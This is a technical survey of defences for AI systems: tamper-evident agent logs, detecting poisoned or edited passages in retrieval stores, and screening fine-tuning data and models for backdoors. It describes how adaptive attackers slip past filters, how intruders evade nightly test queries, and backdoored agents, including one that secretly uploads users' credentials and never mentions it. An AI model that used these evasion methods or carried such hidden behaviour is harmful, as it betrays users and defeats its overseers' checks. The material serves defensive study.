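These proofs do not detect an attack called a split view. An intruder who controls the log server can keep two logs, one with the edit to chunk 812 and one without it. The server shows the log with the edit to the program that checks the store every night, and the log without it to the security team. Each log is consistent with its own past, so every proof succeeds. The program and the team can discover the deception only by comparing the roots they received.

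Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this by splitting a log at ten different points. A hash chain and a Merkle tree alone detected none of the splits, but comparison with the published hashes detected all ten.

According to *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), Certificate Transparency's designers recognised the danger of a log showing different histories to different readers and wanted readers to exchange the roots they had seen, but left the details for later. A later solution is witness cosigning, in which several independent organisations sign each root and readers reject any root without those signatures. To present two histories, an intruder then has to deceive or compromise the witnesses as well.

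### Three systems for recording agents

Agent Flight Recorder, NovaFabric and PunkGo apply these methods to AI agents. NovaFabric saves each run as a package, signs it and adds an outside timestamp. It then enters the package in a log, and witnesses can cosign the log's roots. PunkGo, which Zhang's paper describes, is for agents on a person's own computer. Every action has to go through one small program that checks the agent's permissions and adds an entry to a Merkle tree.

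| System | Measured cost | Tampering detected in tests | Important gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Flight Recorder | 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event | Edits, deletions, reordering and split logs, at every position tested | Records nothing about actions that bypass it |
| NovaFabric | 76 kilobytes per agent run | A changed field, a removed seal and an altered timestamp | Anyone with the signing key can seal a false record |
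| PunkGo | 0.7–1.3 milliseconds per action | An edit made directly in its database | An intruder with full control of the computer can rebuild the whole log |

The protection adds negligible overhead for an agent that spends seconds waiting for a model. In the Agent Flight Recorder tests, plain logging took 20 microseconds and 272 bytes per event, and the protection added about 28 microseconds and 240 bytes. One event in every hundred took about 30 milliseconds because the recorder prepared and signed a message to the blockchain.

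Scale could be more of a problem. PunkGo handled about 400 actions a second, but it loads the whole tree to produce a proof, and Zhang found a test with 100,000 entries impractical. NovaFabric's server never accepted more than about 62 packages a second, however many machines were sending them.

The evidence for detection is weaker than the perfect scores suggest. Each system's developers ran their own tests, mostly on artificial activity, and tried a few attacks that the mathematics guarantees the system will catch. The tests show that the software works as designed, but not how well it would withstand an intruder who looks for a way around it.

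### Events that never reach the log

The easiest way around a tamper-evident log is to keep the event from being recorded. *Hearsay* (2026) examined sixteen frameworks for building agents. In all of them, only the harness, the software that passes prompts to the model and carries out its actions, wrote the record. An intruder who controls the harness can therefore leave things out. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, reports a test with 28 omissions and fabrications. A hash chain on the harness's own log revealed none of them, because the false log was a valid chain, while a second log outside the harness revealed all 28.

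Reading the record carefully is a poor substitute for a second log. In *Hearsay*'s tests, the best reader noticed only half of the alterations.

For a retrieval store, the database's own audit log can serve as the second record if the database sends it straight to another machine. The defender compares it with the application's log. A write that appears only in the database's log bypassed the application, and one that appears only in the application's log either failed or never happened. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a stronger version, in which the service that receives an agent's request signs a receipt and publishes it, encrypted, to a log with witnesses. A compromised agent then can't hide the request. The receipts help less if the intruder also controls the service that issues them.

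Zhao proves a limit on what any such comparison can show. A single unauthorised write in a reliable second log disproves the claim that every write was approved. To confirm the claim, the defender has to rule out any write that both logs missed. The defender might be able to do this if every write has to go through one gateway, but not if an administrator can edit the database files directly.

Entries can also go missing without an intruder. When Seyedkazemi Ardebili checked an early version of NovaFabric, three types of record (network calls, file changes and human approvals) were empty in every run, although the software had reported no errors. After repairs, the packages contained on average 65% of the record types that each test scenario called for, partly because NovaFabric couldn't yet capture some types of event. Anyone who installs a logging system should make a few known writes and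 check that each one appears in the log.

The defender also has to decide what happens when the log is unavailable. NovaFabric never delays the agent, so it drops or summarises events when its local storage is full. An intruder might be able to exploit this by flooding the log before making a change. For a retrieval store, it would be safer to have the database refuse each write until the log has accepted its entry. Users can usually wait a few minutes for a document update, but answers are harder to delay, and a company may reasonably decide to keep answering with incomplete logs for a while.

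### Deleting personal data without breaking the chain

Prompts and answers often contain personal information, which a company may have to delete when a customer asks or a retention period ends. If the text is part of the hash chain, deleting it breaks the chain just as tampering would.

The usual solution is to chain only a hash of the text and store the encrypted text separately. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) uses this design for a gateway that approves or refuses agents' actions. When the retention period ends, the gateway clears the encrypted text but keeps the entry, so the chain still verifies. An investigator can still see what was decided but can no longer read the conversation behind it. The gateway also logs the deletion so that investigators can tell a routine deletion from an intruder's.

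Clearing the text in the live database doesn't remove it from backups, especially those in write-once storage. Destroying the encryption key makes every copy unreadable, but only if nobody can recreate the key. Agent Flight Recorder derives each event's key from a key for the whole batch, so Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that deleting the event's key is not enough. The batch key comes from a master secret, so by the same reasoning anyone who still has that secret could recreate the batch key. A separate random key for each conversation would avoid the problem, but the company would have many more keys to manage.

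The remaining hash can reveal information too. If the deleted text was a phone number, anyone with the log could hash every possible number until one matched. Adding a long random value to the text before hashing prevents this, as long as the company deletes the random value along with the text. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that the result always counts as deletion under privacy law.

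Automatically removing secrets from logs can also remove evidence. NovaFabric scans its records for passwords and access keys, and in one test it removed all 14 types of planted credential. It also removed three of nine harmless items (a code version's identifier, a file's hash and a run's identifier) because they looked like keys. Seyedkazemi Ardebili has since corrected the rules. Someone investigating tampering would need those identifiers and hashes, so a company should test its redaction software on hashes as well as passwords.

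The EU's AI Act also requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. According to Zhao, this requirement starts on 2 December 2027 for systems in listed high-risk uses and on 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. The Act does not prescribe hash chains or any other tamper-evident format. Zhang cites a minimum retention period of six months, which may be too short if an intruder goes unnoticed for longer.

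### Accurate records of false information

A complete and unaltered log can still mislead an investigator if the information was false when it arrived. An agent using PunkGo runs its own commands and reports the results. PunkGo checks the format of each report and records it, so in Zhang's words it "records what the actor claims". Similarly, if an intruder alters a document during ingestion, the log will accurately record the hash of the altered text.

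Account names can be just as misleading. Commands sent through Lilli's SQL injection flaw would probably have appeared in an audit log under the application's own account, which also makes legitimate writes routinely. To tell them apart, an investigator would need the web request behind each write, so the audit log and the web request log should record a shared request number.

Approvals raise a similar problem. Zhao describes an invented case in which an agent's log records an employee clicking "confirm" before an email went out, but the separate authorisation server has no record of any approval. The log proves only that someone using the employee's account clicked, or that the agent's software recorded a click. When a change needs an approver's signature, the signature should therefore cover the exact new text and appear in the log entry.

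## Finding altered passages in a retrieval index

A complete log of writes shows a defender which chunks an intruder changed. If the log has gaps, the defender has to find the changes in the retrieval store itself. This is fairly easy if the defender can compare the store with a trustworthy older copy. Without one, the defender has to judge passages by how they read, how closely they resemble each other and how they affect answers, and a careful intruder can get past most of these checks.

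### Comparing the store with a signed snapshot

A signed snapshot is a dated copy of the store with a signature that covers all of it. The defender hashes every live chunk, along with its metadata and vector, and compares the hashes with those in the snapshot. This shows which chunks someone has added, deleted or edited since the snapshot. The defender should keep the text in the snapshot as well as the hashes, because a hash can't be used to recover an edited chunk's original wording.

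Most of the differences will be legitimate, so the next step is to match each one with an approved change. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis make this easier by requiring every update to list in advance the chunks it will add, replace or delete. Any difference not listed in an approved update is suspicious, whatever the passage contains. Somebody who knows the subject can then read the differences that were listed.

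Narrowing the search this way matters more than having a good detector. Suppose an intruder has altered five chunks in a store of a million. The defender has a detector that catches 95% of altered chunks and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones. If it scans the whole store, the expected results are

$$0.95\times 5=4.75\ \text{real alerts},\qquad 0.01\times 999{,}995\approx 10{,}000\ \text{false alarms}.$$

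Only about one alert in 2,100 is real. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each alert would need more than eight working weeks to check them all.

Suppose a snapshot from before the break-in shows that only 2,000 chunks have changed. The same detector still finds 4.75 of the five altered chunks on average, but it raises only about 20 false alarms (1% of 1,995), so roughly one alert in five is real. The reviewer could instead read all 2,000 differences in about 67 hours, which would avoid the detector's 5% chance of missing each altered chunk.

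A company whose oldest snapshot dates from after the break-in, or that has none, has to use weaker evidence.

### Looking for unnatural text

Some attacks use strings of odd words that an algorithm has optimised to rank well or to control the model. A perplexity filter looks for such text by measuring how well a language model can predict each word from the words before it. For a passage of $N$ words,

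$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right).$$

If the model assigns every token (often part of a word) a probability of 1 in 30, the perplexity is 30. The filter flags any passage whose perplexity is above a chosen limit.

*Semantic Chameleon* gives typical values of 20 to 40 for web text and 50 to 80 for technical documentation. Its simulated attacker kept the optimised documents below 100. A company could set a lower limit, but it would then start to flag its own technical manuals.

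Fluent false passages are a bigger problem. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes how a perplexity filter performed on the poisoned passages from the PoisonedRAG experiments. Its AUC was 0.25 on one dataset and 0.12 on another, both worse than guessing. The poisoned passages usually looked more natural than the genuine ones because a language model had written them. A filter for exact duplicates removed none of them because each was worded slightly differently.

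### Comparing the retrieved passages

Other detectors examine only the few passages that a search returns for a question. They can catch a poisoned passage before it reaches the model, but only after somebody asks a question that retrieves it.

RAGDefender, which Kim, Lee and Koo (2025) describe in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*, looks for passages that are too alike. Attackers often plant several passages that support the same false answer. In one dataset, the average cosine between poisoned passages was 0.976, compared with 0.309 between genuine ones. For simple factual questions, the filter works in two stages:

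1. It estimates the number of poisoned passages, $N$. To do this, it sorts the retrieved passages into two clusters and picks out five prominent words. If most passages contain more than half of those words, $N$ is the size of the larger cluster. Otherwise it is the size of the smaller one.
2. It finds the $\binom{N}{2}$ most similar pairs of passages, or one pair if $N$ is 1. It then removes the $N$ passages that feature most strongly in those pairs.

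If $N$ is 3, for example, the filter looks at the three most similar pairs. Three near-identical poisoned passages form three pairs, so the filter removes all three passages. In a test with four poisoned passages for every genuine one, RAGDefender cut the attack success rate on Google's Gemini from 89% to 2%. It needs no extra calls to a language model.

The method is less suited to a single altered passage. Each cluster contains at least one passage, so $N$ is never zero and the filter always removes something. When $N$ is 1, it removes one of the two most similar passages, which could be two genuine passages that agree with each other. In tests by Kim and colleagues without an attack, accuracy fell by at most 2%. But the questions were simple and only one passage in each clean set held the answer, so the filter could usually remove a different passage without affecting the result.

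TrustRAG also starts by clustering the retrieved passages and removing suspicious ones. The language model then compares the rest with what it learned in training and resolves any conflicts. This second step could help with a question about a capital city, but not with one about a company's private approval limits, which the model has never seen.

RobustRAG has the model answer from each passage separately, then combines the answers. If four passages give a spending limit of $500 and one gives $900, the combined answer is $500. Because the model processes each passage in isolation, a claim in one passage that the others are outdated can't affect the answers drawn from them. The method also has a mathematical guarantee for a limited number of corrupted passages.

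However, voting works only if the genuine passages outnumber the false ones. In the four-to-one test, RobustRAG cut attack success on Gemini only from 89% to 69%. It also took an average of 9.6 seconds per question across six models, compared with 0.8 for RAGDefender. In the CorruptRAG study, most questions had fewer than three relevant passages among the top five, so an intruder who edits one or two could often win the vote.

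RevPRAG checks a language model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes a prompt, for patterns associated with poisoned passages. A company that uses a model through a hosted service usually can't see these numbers. Mohanty and colleagues add that RevPRAG's evaluation did not include an attacker who adapts to the patterns it looks for.

### Unusual retrieval scores

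Search scores can also reveal an attack. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) tested one detector that measures gaps between the scores and another that measures their spread, each set to flag about 1% of clean questions. On HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one passage, each detector caught 59 of 60 successful attacks that planted one passage per question, but neither caught any of the 96 successful attacks that planted five.

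This is probably because a single planted passage scores well above the genuine ones, while five fill the whole list with similar scores. RAGDefender is instead weaker against a single planted passage, so a defender might catch more by running both methods. Both could still miss an edited chunk, because its search score hardly changes and no other passage is nearly identical to it.

*Semantic Chameleon* tested a measure that uses a longer history of searches. If sensitive questions retrieve a document $s$ times and ordinary questions retrieve it $b$ times, its score is

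$$\frac{s}{s+b}.$$

A score near 1 is suspicious because many planted documents are not retrieved until someone asks the targeted question. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the detector caught 67% of the poisoned documents in a test on 96,561 Wikipedia articles, and checking every article daily would produce about ten false alarms a day. On 67,941 posts about computer security, it caught only 17%, and daily checks would produce about seven false alarms. These results are exploratory and come from few attacks, but they suggest that a company should test a detector on its own documents first. A genuine page of bank details would also score near 1 both before and after an intruder changed the account number, so the score would not reveal the change.

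### How TriShieldRAG's layers failed together

Defenders can respond to these weaknesses by combining several checks, so that an attacker has to beat all of them. Mohanty and colleagues built TriShieldRAG to do this with three layers.

The first layer screens each document as it enters the store. It adds 0.5 to a document's suspicion score for copying the target question word for word, 0.4 for being short and containing a question-like sentence, and 0.3 for stock phrases such as "verified records". It also checks for repetitive wording and blocks any document that scores 0.5 or more.

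The second layer gives each retrieved passage a trust score,

$$\text{trust}=0.45\,(\text{source})+0.35\,(\text{consistency})+0.20\,(\text{relevance}),$$

and drops any passage below 0.35. Consistency measures how much vocabulary the passage shares with the other retrieved passages.

In the third layer, three models from different companies (Claude, Mistral Small and Llama 3.2) each answer the query using the remaining passages. The system accepts an answer if at least two models agree on it. Otherwise, it drops the least trusted third of the passages, searches again and asks the models once more.

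Mohanty and colleagues used PoisonedRAG's poisoned passages, five for each of 100 questions per dataset. The adaptive attacker changed them only by leaving out the copied question and giving each document an ordinary title. These changes required no new false text and no access to the search software. The table shows attack success rates on HotpotQA and Natural Questions, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages.

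| Dataset | Defence | Original attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | None | 79% | 56% |
| Natural Questions | TriShieldRAG | 1% | 62% |
| HotpotQA | None | 89% | 86% |
| HotpotQA | TriShieldRAG | 10% | 85% |

One rule in the first layer accounted for almost all of the success against the original attack. Every original poisoned document scored exactly 0.5, just enough to be blocked, and the whole score came from the copied question. Without the copied question, all 500 documents for each dataset got through.

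The first layer forced the attacker to leave out the question, which on Natural Questions cut the success rate against an undefended system from 79% to 56%, probably because the passages ranked lower. But the other two layers provided no protection. The full system did six points worse than no defence on Natural Questions and one point better on HotpotQA, so it isn't clear that it generally does harm.

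The second and third layers failed together because both relied on the same retrieved passages. Poisoned passages that make the same false claim share a lot of vocabulary, so they can look more consistent than genuine ones. Mohanty and colleagues had expected this to happen once more than half of the passages were poisoned. It happened at 21% on the Natural Questions dataset, 25% on HotpotQA and 56% on MS MARCO. Above those levels, the second layer scored the false passages as more consistent. When the three models disagreed, the third layer dropped the least trusted passages, which could now be the genuine ones.

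In another test on Natural Questions, the researchers fixed how many of the five retrieved passages were poisoned, and the first layer again blocked nothing.

| Poisoned passages out of five | Attack success | Average agreement between models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 |

The models agreed most when every passage was false. Using models from three companies didn't make their mistakes independent, because all three read the same text. On several questions Claude gave the right answer or pointed out the contradiction, but the two smaller models outvoted it. RobustRAG avoids this particular problem by reading each passage separately.

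The test also favoured the defence because the poisoned documents carried the source label "POISONED". The second layer gave that label a source score of 0.1, compared with 0.5 for unknown sources. A trusted document edited by an intruder keeps its source score of 1, so its trust score is at least 0.45 and the second layer can never drop it.

### Why RAGDefender did better against adaptive attackers

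Kim and colleagues report much better results for RAGDefender against attackers who knew how it worked. The attackers planted two poisoned passages for every genuine one in MS MARCO and tried to make the poisoned passages look less alike. RAGDefender cut attack success from 97% to 15%. The rate was 12% when the attackers replaced words with synonyms, 8% when they paraphrased and 13% when they combined the methods.

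The figures don't show that RAGDefender would have stopped TriShieldRAG's attacker, because the two tests used different search software and language models and gave the attackers different tasks. TriShieldRAG's attacker only had to remove a copied question. RAGDefender's attackers had the harder task of disguising the similarity between passages that still had to match the same question and support the same false answer.

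An attacker could avoid similarity between planted passages by using only one. Kim and colleagues tested this on HotpotQA with Vicuna-7B, a small open model, and the attack succeeded 20% of the time. They did not test edits to genuine passages, and they list stronger adaptive attacks as an open problem.

RAGDefender's performance also depends on the system around it. With BlendedRAG, which combines several kinds of search, the filter reduced average attack success only from 90% to 62%, even though the attacker did not try to evade it. The test was severe, with six poisoned passages for every genuine one, but under the same conditions the filter reduced success to 19% and 13% with two other RAG designs.

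### When a defence adds errors

A filter can also cause wrong answers by removing good evidence. With no poisoned passages, TriShieldRAG discarded a genuine passage on 11 of 100 questions because its three models worded the same fact differently and the system treated this as disagreement.

An attack success rate can hide cases where a defence introduces the attacker's answer, because it only counts successes across all questions. Dahal and Xiong compared the answers to each question with and without a defence, which reveals these cases. If $P$ is the share of questions on which the defence prevents the attacker's answer and $J$ is the share on which it introduces that answer, the attack success rate falls by $P-J$.

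The researchers adapted TrustRAG to their test system and ran it on 100 HotpotQA questions with one poisoned passage each. It removed the attacker's answer from 20 responses and introduced it into 20 others, so 60 responses contained that answer with or without TrustRAG. But this count included responses that mentioned the false answer only to reject it. When the researchers read the 40 responses that had changed, they found that TrustRAG had actually prevented the false answer in 16 and introduced it in 6. TrustRAG therefore helped, though less than the 16 preventions alone would suggest.

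Telling the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence increased the share of responses endorsing the attacker's answer from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on Natural Questions, as graded by a language model. A company should therefore test any filter on attacks before using it, and also compare the system's answers on clean data with and without the filter.

### A single changed number

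An insider, or an intruder with the same access, may change only one figure in a genuine passage. The text still reads naturally, and there are no similar copies for a cluster detector to find. Such edits also barely change the embedding vector. In *RAGShield*, Patil (2026) raised a tax deduction from $15,000 to $65,000 and measured a cosine similarity of 0.9998 between the old and new vectors. A check that only requires a similarity of 0.999 between the stored vector and the text's current embedding would therefore accept the new text with the old vector.

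Many embedding models average the numbers they compute for each token. If an edit changes $t$ of a passage's $n$ tokens, and no token's numbers move by more than $B$, then

$$\|\text{new vector}-\text{old vector}\|\le \frac{t}{n}B.$$

Changing two tokens out of 200 would move the average by at most 1% of $B$, however large the change in dollars. The proof assumes that the other 198 tokens keep the same numbers. In most modern embedding models, each token's numbers also depend on its neighbours, so the measurements are better evidence than the proof. Across 174 edits and two models, no edit moved the vector far enough to exceed either of the two looser detection limits, and only four results exceeded the strictest.

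Patil's RAGShield, which is unrelated to TriShieldRAG, compares figures directly across passages. It uses text patterns to extract each amount and what it refers to, such as "standard deduction, single filer, $15,000", and looks for the same item in other passages. If three other passages give $15,000 and a new one gives $15,500, RAGShield blocks the new one. In a test on US tax publications, it caught all 430 altered figures, while an embedding-based detector caught 79.

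There are three reasons to expect worse results in practice:

- Patil altered only figures that appeared in at least two passages. These covered 86 of the 199 items in the register, and RAGShield can't verify a figure that appears only once. Many of a company's private figures probably do appear only once.
- Attackers who knew the method could write "$15.5K", spell the number out or give it as a percentage of last year's figure. RAGShield caught 69.1% of their attempts. Patil argues that these formats also make a language model less likely to use the number, but current models would probably have little trouble with "$15.5K".
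- The false-alarm test used 100 general passages that contained no government figures, so it shows little about stores full of numbers. Old and new versions of a policy often disagree for good reasons.

RAGShield also builds its register from the store, so a company should build it from a copy made before the break-in. In one test, RAGShield detected 83% of attacks when a third of the register's sources were false, but only 45.8% when all of them were.

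A more general approach is to use a language model trained to recognise contradictions. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested one as a screen for updates that silently changed a fact. Its AUC was 0.18, far worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The model tended to classify a near-copy with one changed fact as agreeing with the original, because almost all the words matched.

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis then tried looking for near-copies directly, which scored 0.998 in an exploratory test. But an attacker could defeat this check by rewriting the whole passage, and an honest correction is also a near-copy with one changed fact. Because nobody can tell from the text alone whether a change was authorised, they recommend relying on editors' approval and using such checks only as extra evidence.

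### Asking the same questions every night

A defender can also run a fixed set of test questions at regular intervals to detect changed answers. For each question, the defender records the correct answer and the hashes of the chunks that the search should return. The system raises an alarm if a chunk's hash changes and no approved update explains it, even if the answer is still correct. Comparing hashes is more reliable than comparing answers because a language model may word the same answer differently each time.

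The choice of questions matters most. In a store of 4 million chunks, 500 questions that retrieve ten chunks each can cover at most 5,000 chunks, or 0.125%. General questions are unlikely to help, since the PoisonedRAG attack changed none of the answers to 1,000 questions it didn't target. The defender should ask about the facts that would do the most damage if someone changed them, such as suppliers' bank details, payment limits and safety instructions.

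RAGShield also includes a calendar of when official US figures normally change, so it would flag a new tax deduction that appeared in June. The calendar alone caught 22 of 100 attacks in a test on a smaller collection. An intruder can avoid this check by waiting for the annual update.

An intruder who can read the logs may recognise a list of questions that recurs every night and avoid altering those answers. The defender can make this harder by sending the questions from ordinary user accounts at irregular times and varying the wording. Varied wording may also expose a vector that an intruder has altered to match one phrasing. The expected answers should come from trusted source documents or the people responsible for those documents. If the defender copied the expected answers from the live system, any false answer already there would pass the test.

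## Checking fine-tuning data and the model trained on it

Deleting a poisoned example after training doesn't repair the model, so a company has two good opportunities to catch poisoning. It can check the data file just before training and the new model before anyone relies on it.

In the earlier example, a model assesses suppliers but recommends one company whenever a question contains a certain product code. To plant this backdoor, an intruder edits 100 of the 10,000 examples that a script has selected from the logs. A hundred is slightly more than Souly and colleagues needed for a working backdoor.

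### Filters for the training file

A word-frequency filter compares how often each word appears in the new dataset and in a trusted older one, and flags examples containing words that have become much more common. If the product code appears 100 times in the new file and never in the old one, it will rank near the top of the flagged words. So will the codes of any products launched since the older dataset was made, so somebody still has to read the flagged examples.

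Draganov and colleagues tried this filter on an older kind of attack, in which every poisoned example contained the invented word "BadMagick", and it caught all of them with no false alarms. The filter is much less reliable when the poison uses ordinary words. When given a clean copy of the data for reference, it caught every poisoned example in a dataset that gives a model the persona of Adolf Hitler, but none in a dataset about Israeli dishes.

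A language-model judge can catch content that is suspicious because of its meaning. In the same study, GPT-5.1-mini looked through 1,000 examples for suspicious themes, then removed every example that matched one. It also caught all the BadMagick examples, but it flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset, equivalent to 780 examples in the supplier file. Sampling only 1,000 examples for themes can miss a small attack. A sample of that size from the supplier file would contain about ten altered examples, but a sample from a file of 100,000 with only 50 altered examples would contain none about 60% of the time.

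Activation clustering and spectral signatures represent each example as a vector, taken either from an embedding model or from the activations of the model being trained. Activation clustering sorts the vectors into groups and looks for a small group separate from the rest. The 100 altered examples might form such a group because they share a product code and a recommended company.

The spectral method finds the direction $v$ in which the vectors vary most. It then scores each example by how far its vector $r_i$ lies from the average $\bar r$ in that direction, and removes the highest scorers:

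$$s_i=\big((r_i-\bar r)\cdot v\big)^2$$

This works only if the poison accounts for much of the variation. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the examples is poisoned, and the poison moves their vectors a distance $d$ in some direction. If clean examples have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in that direction, the variance of the whole dataset is

$$\sigma^2+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)d^2.$$

If 1% of the data is poisoned, $d$ must be about ten times $\sigma$ for the poison to double the clean data's variance. If half the data is poisoned, $d$ only needs to be twice $\sigma$. If all of the data is poisoned, the extra term is zero and the method cannot detect the poison.

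### How Phantom Transfer passed the filters

Draganov and colleagues first published their Phantom Transfer attack in February 2026 and have since revised the paper. The attack builds on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the text is unrelated to it. For example, training on strings of numbers can make a model express a preference for owls if the model that generated the numbers did. Subliminal learning mostly failed when the two models were of different kinds, but Phantom Transfer often works between models from different companies.

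The researchers made the poisoned data in two steps:

1. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom, and had it give short answers to ordinary requests.
2. They discarded every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns related to the subject, such as "British" or "sterling", and every answer in which another model detected any favour towards it.

In one of the remaining examples, the question is what an API is and the answer is "A software intermediary." Different models trained on these examples still became much more likely to name the chosen subject when asked about their favourites. The table shows the main filters' results. The middle column covers four subjects, and the last column shows how often GPT-4.1 named Catholicism after training on the filtered data.

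| Defence | Poisoned examples flagged | GPT-4.1 names Catholicism |
|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% of the data | – | 64% |
| Word frequency, with ordinary data as the reference | 4.1–5.1% | 74% |
| Word frequency, with a clean version of the same dataset as the reference | 4.3–5.4% | 80% |
| Judge not told about the attack | 0.1–1.2% | 74% |
| Judge told the subject and the method | 1.4–5.8% | 66% |
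| Another model rewrites every answer | – | 44% |

The ordinary word-frequency filter flagged 3.6% of clean data, so it barely distinguished poisoned examples from harmless ones. Rewriting worked best. With the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini, it cut how often the model named Ronald Reagan from 78% to 24%, which is useful but still leaves a strong bias.

By the paper's count, 11 defences did not consistently stop the attack. One of them seems to be the random removal in the table's first row, which is a control. The five that are not in the table include activation clustering, spectral signatures and a classifier trained on real poisoned examples. The classifier eliminated the bias towards Stalin in GPT-4.1 Mini, but the model still named the other three subjects 34% to 56% of the time.

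These results are less discouraging for a company with a mostly clean file. Every example in the paper's datasets appears to have been poisoned, so activation clustering and spectral signatures had no clean majority to compare the poison with. Their failure is therefore weak evidence of how they would do on the supplier file. The informed judge's failure is stronger evidence, because the judge had a description of the attack and didn't need clean examples for contrast.

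Draganov and colleagues also made a backdoor version, in which a mention of Reagan increased the model's preference for Catholicism. Half of its 50,000 examples were poisoned, and the backdoor still worked after filtering by the informed judge and after rewriting. The attack worked much better on open-ended requests than on more constrained ones. The researchers saw nothing wrong in the samples but didn't formally test whether human reviewers would.

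To turn an approved file into one of these datasets, an intruder would have to replace nearly all of the answers, or 25,000 of them for the backdoor. Comparing the file's hashes with a signed snapshot would reveal the replacements immediately, even if they looked innocent. The same comparison would also list the 100 edits in the supplier file, if the snapshot was taken before they were made.

The comparison doesn't help if there was never a clean version. Many companies use one model to write training answers for another. An intruder who adds a sentence to the first model's system prompt could bias every answer before anyone signs the file. Changing a live assistant's prompt could bias logged conversations in the same way. The provenance record for a training set should include the hash of the system prompt behind each answer, so a reviewer can spot unapproved prompts.

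### Questioning the finished model

After training, the company can examine the new model, and it usually still has access to the base model. The simplest check is to ask the new model questions. Draganov and colleagues asked questions like "What's your favourite thing?" and had GPT-5 judge whether anything seemed off. GPT-5 flagged the model with the constant pro-Reagan bias in 100% of evaluations, but it also flagged an unpoisoned model in 30%.

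Two other methods worked less well. Petri, an automated tool in which one language model questions another and a third judges the conversation, barely distinguished the poisoned models from the clean one. Starting the model's answer for it, with words such as "My loyalty is to", gave mixed results. This method and direct questioning both did much worse on the backdoored models.

A constant bias can show up in any answer on the subject, so an auditor needs only a few relevant questions to find it. If a particular product code triggers the bias, an auditor could ask the supplier model 200 sensible questions about prices and delivery times without using that code, and every answer would be honest. Asking the model whether it has a hidden preference is not a reliable check, because the training examples never taught it to describe the preference.

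Benchmarks have the same weakness because they average over ordinary questions. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained small agents to run an extra command that uploaded the user's credentials whenever the system date was in 2026. When the agents always picked the most likely next word, they ran this command on at least 99.6% of requests with the trigger, usually alongside the command the user had asked for, and never mentioned it. Yet on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of factual accuracy, the larger poisoned model scored within 0.3 points of a model trained on the same conversations without the poison.

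A trigger can also depend on the system around the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists tool names, permissions and events spread over several turns among the possible triggers. A company should therefore test a model with the tools and prompts it will have once deployed, and vary conditions such as the date.

### Making a hidden behaviour slip out

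Pallakonda and colleagues found that an auditor can sometimes expose a backdoor without knowing the trigger by raising the model's temperature, a setting that controls how often it picks less likely words. Their poisoned agents ran the hidden command on at most 0.6% of ordinary requests at the lowest temperature, and on 2.1% to 4.1% at a temperature of 2.0. The clean model never ran it in 12,000 trials.

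The researchers knew the exact command and searched for it, but a company would have to recognise an unexpected command by what it does. Pallakonda and colleagues suggest this approach but did not test it. Detection would be harder still with the supplier model, because a stray recommendation of a real company looks like an ordinary answer.

The company can also check each of an agent's commands before it runs. The paper's monitor uses a small classifier to flag dangerous commands, then asks a language model whether the user's request justified them. The recommended version caught every malicious command and wrongly blocked 1.73% of legitimate ones. However, all the malicious commands were copies of the same upload, so the monitor caught that attack consistently, but the test doesn't show whether it would catch others.

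### Giving an auditor the data as well

An auditor who can read the training file can look for possible triggers and then try them on the model. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) automated this in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, using an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4. The agent could read the dataset, query the base and fine-tuned models, and run tests on both. It then gave the training job a risk score from 0 to 10.

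In one audit, the agent noticed that some examples used a cipher, worked out the code and sent the base and fine-tuned models an encoded request for bomb-making instructions. The base model gave a confused reply, while the fine-tuned model gave a harmful answer in the same cipher. The agent also found triggers in the data and confirmed that they switched off the model's safety training.

The researchers tested eight attacks and five harmless training jobs, with 20 audits of each. The table shows the share of audits of malicious jobs that scored above the threshold at two false-alarm rates.

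| What the auditor could do | Detected, 0% false alarms | Detected, 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Question both models | 0% | 1.4% |
| Read the training data | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| Read the data and question the models | 5.6% | 20.3% |
| The same, and run a set of harmful requests adapted to the suspected attack | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| All of these, plus summaries of the whole dataset and the ability to run code | 6.2% | 56.2% |
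| Read the data and question the models, with a further agent reviewing ten such audits | 49.4% | 50.7% |

Questioning the models without examining the data was almost useless. The summaries helped the agent find an attack in which only 1% of the examples were harmful, the same share as in the supplier file. Subliminal learning was the hardest attack to detect, because nothing in the data revealed the trait.

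The false-alarm rates are imprecise because they come from only 100 audits of harmless jobs for each set of tools, so a rate of 1% means one false alarm. Raising the threshold to exclude that one false alarm cut detection with all the tools from 56.2% to 6.2%. Some false alarms also had a real cause, because harmless training can weaken a model's safeguards.

False alarms matter less to a company that trains one model a month than to a provider that handles thousands of jobs. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the company would see one about every eight years. But accepting a higher rate wouldn't help it much, since detection with all the tools rose only to 60.1% at a rate of 5%. Newer models would probably make better auditors than Claude Sonnet 4.

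Egler and colleagues designed the agent for providers whose customers might be trying to remove a model's safeguards, so it looks for harmful answers. A recommendation of the wrong supplier would not score as harmful. To detect that kind of change, the company would have to tell the agent what the training was meant to teach and ask it to report any other change. The study did not test this use.

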